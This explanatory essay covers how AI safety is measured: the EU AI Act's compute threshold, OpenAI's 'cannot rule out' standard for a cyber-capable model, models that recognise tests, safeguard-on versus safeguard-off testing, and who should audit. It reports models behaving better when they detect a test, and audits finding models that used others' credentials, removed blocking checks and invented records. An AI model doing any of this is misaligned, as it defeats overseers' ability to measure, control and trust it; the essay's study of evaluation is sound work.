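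The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual calculations with decimal numbers). A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as 6 × the number of parameters × the number of tokens, where parameters are the values a model learns and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. By this estimate, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 9 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens, which is below the threshold, and 1.02 × 10²⁵ to train on 17 trillion, which is above it.

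The number is useful because developers can calculate it before training, whereas they can't test for dangerous abilities until they have a model. Training compute is also a reasonable proxy for capability. But it doesn't measure safeguards, and a small model trained only on biology could be dangerous far below the threshold. The Act partly allows for this. Developers can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing one.

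### What "cannot rule out" means

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. When OpenAI first acted, it had concluded only that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had this capability, as it reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August.

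That was enough for OpenAI to expand its testing, pause internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and slow Astra's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI still called its evidence "preliminary". After more tests, it decided on 1 September that Astra met the threshold.

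A developer can take precautions unless it can rule out danger, or only once danger has been shown. The choice determines who is harmed by a mistake. If OpenAI slows down for a model that turns out to be harmless, it loses time and money, and its customers wait longer for the model, which some would have used to repair software. If it carries on with a model that turns out to be dangerous, the harm may fall on hospitals and businesses that had no say in the decision. This is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the developer.

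We can calculate how much doubt about the model's safety should be enough for OpenAI to act. Let p be the chance that the model is dangerous, M the harm from missing the danger and D the harm from an unnecessary delay. Acting is better on average if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × D, or equivalently if p is greater than D ÷ (M + D). If missing the danger is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, OpenAI should act whenever p is above 1/51, or about 2%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should act only if p is above 50%.

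Taken literally, though, "cannot rule out" applies to every model, because the rule of three never gives a bound of zero. The phrase is useful only if somebody has decided how small a remaining chance can be ignored, and at OpenAI the developer decides that. The later finding that Astra was Critical doesn't prove that the "cannot rule out" standard is right. To judge the standard, we would also have to count how often it delays a harmless model.

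### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may pick up signs that a situation is artificial and change its behaviour as a result. A speed test doesn't change how a network cable behaves, although a provider might choose to treat the test traffic differently. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

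Models may behave better when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that offered a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told at the start of the instructions that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The result comes from one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

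Safety tests can also understate how safely a model behaves in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a test of whether they respected warnings with how they behaved in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

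A model's belief about what a test is for seems to matter more than whether it recognises the test. When a model's written reasoning correctly identified the aim as respecting warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it guessed that the aim was to resist malicious instructions, it succeeded only 23% of the time, perhaps because it treated a genuine warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen also found in an experiment that telling the models they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong aim moved the results strongly in opposite directions. They caution that they could match tests with real situations only approximately, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap.

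These results make it hard to correct a safety score, because the score could be either too high or too low. They also make it harder to compare versions of a model. Suppose a model takes shortcuts 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises half of the tests, its measured rate is 20.5%. If the next version recognises all of them, the measured rate falls to 7%, even if the model takes just as many shortcuts in real use.

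### Testing with safeguards on or off

A company's chatbot usually includes more than a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests and answers. If a model gives harmful answers to 40% of dangerous requests and a filter stops 99% of those answers, the failure rate is 0.4% in a test of the whole product and 40% in a test with the filter switched off.

Both figures are correct. The lower one describes what the public can get from the product. The higher one matters if someone steals the model, staff use it without the filter, or an attacker gets past the filter. It also matters for any model that people can download, since they can run it without the filter. iAfrica reports that Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter told reporters that anyone who wants to run such a model themselves should know how well it behaves by default.

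Comparing products can therefore be unfair in the same way as comparing models in different harnesses. Ghosh and colleagues note that they tested some systems through the developer's own service, where the developer could add safeguards, while downloadable models often depend on the user to install the filters. A low score for a downloadable model tested without its recommended filters may be a fair warning to careless users, but it underestimates how safe the model could be if a careful company deployed it. Evaluators should report which safeguards were on when they publish a safety score.

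### Who should do the testing

Most public figures on the safety of AI models come from the companies that make them. These companies have a commercial reason to find their products safe, but they also have information that outsiders lack. Hsu and Arnesen could compare tests with real use only because OpenAI has records of how people use its programming agent. Infobae reports that OpenAI's internal audits found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them and invented records without telling the user. Such findings are more believable than a good score would be, because publishing them is against the company's interest.

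РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) points out that the audits don't show how common these problems are. The results depend on the auditors' methods and resources, so a careless audit of a dangerous model may find fewer failures than a thorough audit of a fairly safe one. Companies would also have a reason to search less if regulators punished them for every failure they reported.

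Outside testers have less reason to be lenient, but they can have ties to AI developers. Gray Swan also runs private tests for developers, and it built 12 of its tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models appear on the tracker. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and fully controls the findings. Its results give some support to this claim, since an Nvidia model did worst against hidden instructions, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time.

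Outsiders can also keep their questions secret from developers, which is why Scale's policy head, in the FedScoop report, wants governments to have their own tests. But other researchers can't check whether a secret test's questions are any good. As a compromise, MLCommons publishes a sample of similar prompts, so critics can judge the style of the test without seeing the answers it requires.

An outside team with the developer's access to records could measure safety better. It could draw a random sample of anonymised records from real use, decide which ones show a failure, and publish the failure rate without the developer's permission. This would avoid most of the problem of models recognising tests, because the records would come from ordinary work. The team would still need separate tests for dangers that haven't occurred yet. Those tests would require running the model with its safeguards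 off, which few developers will allow unless a contract or law requires it.
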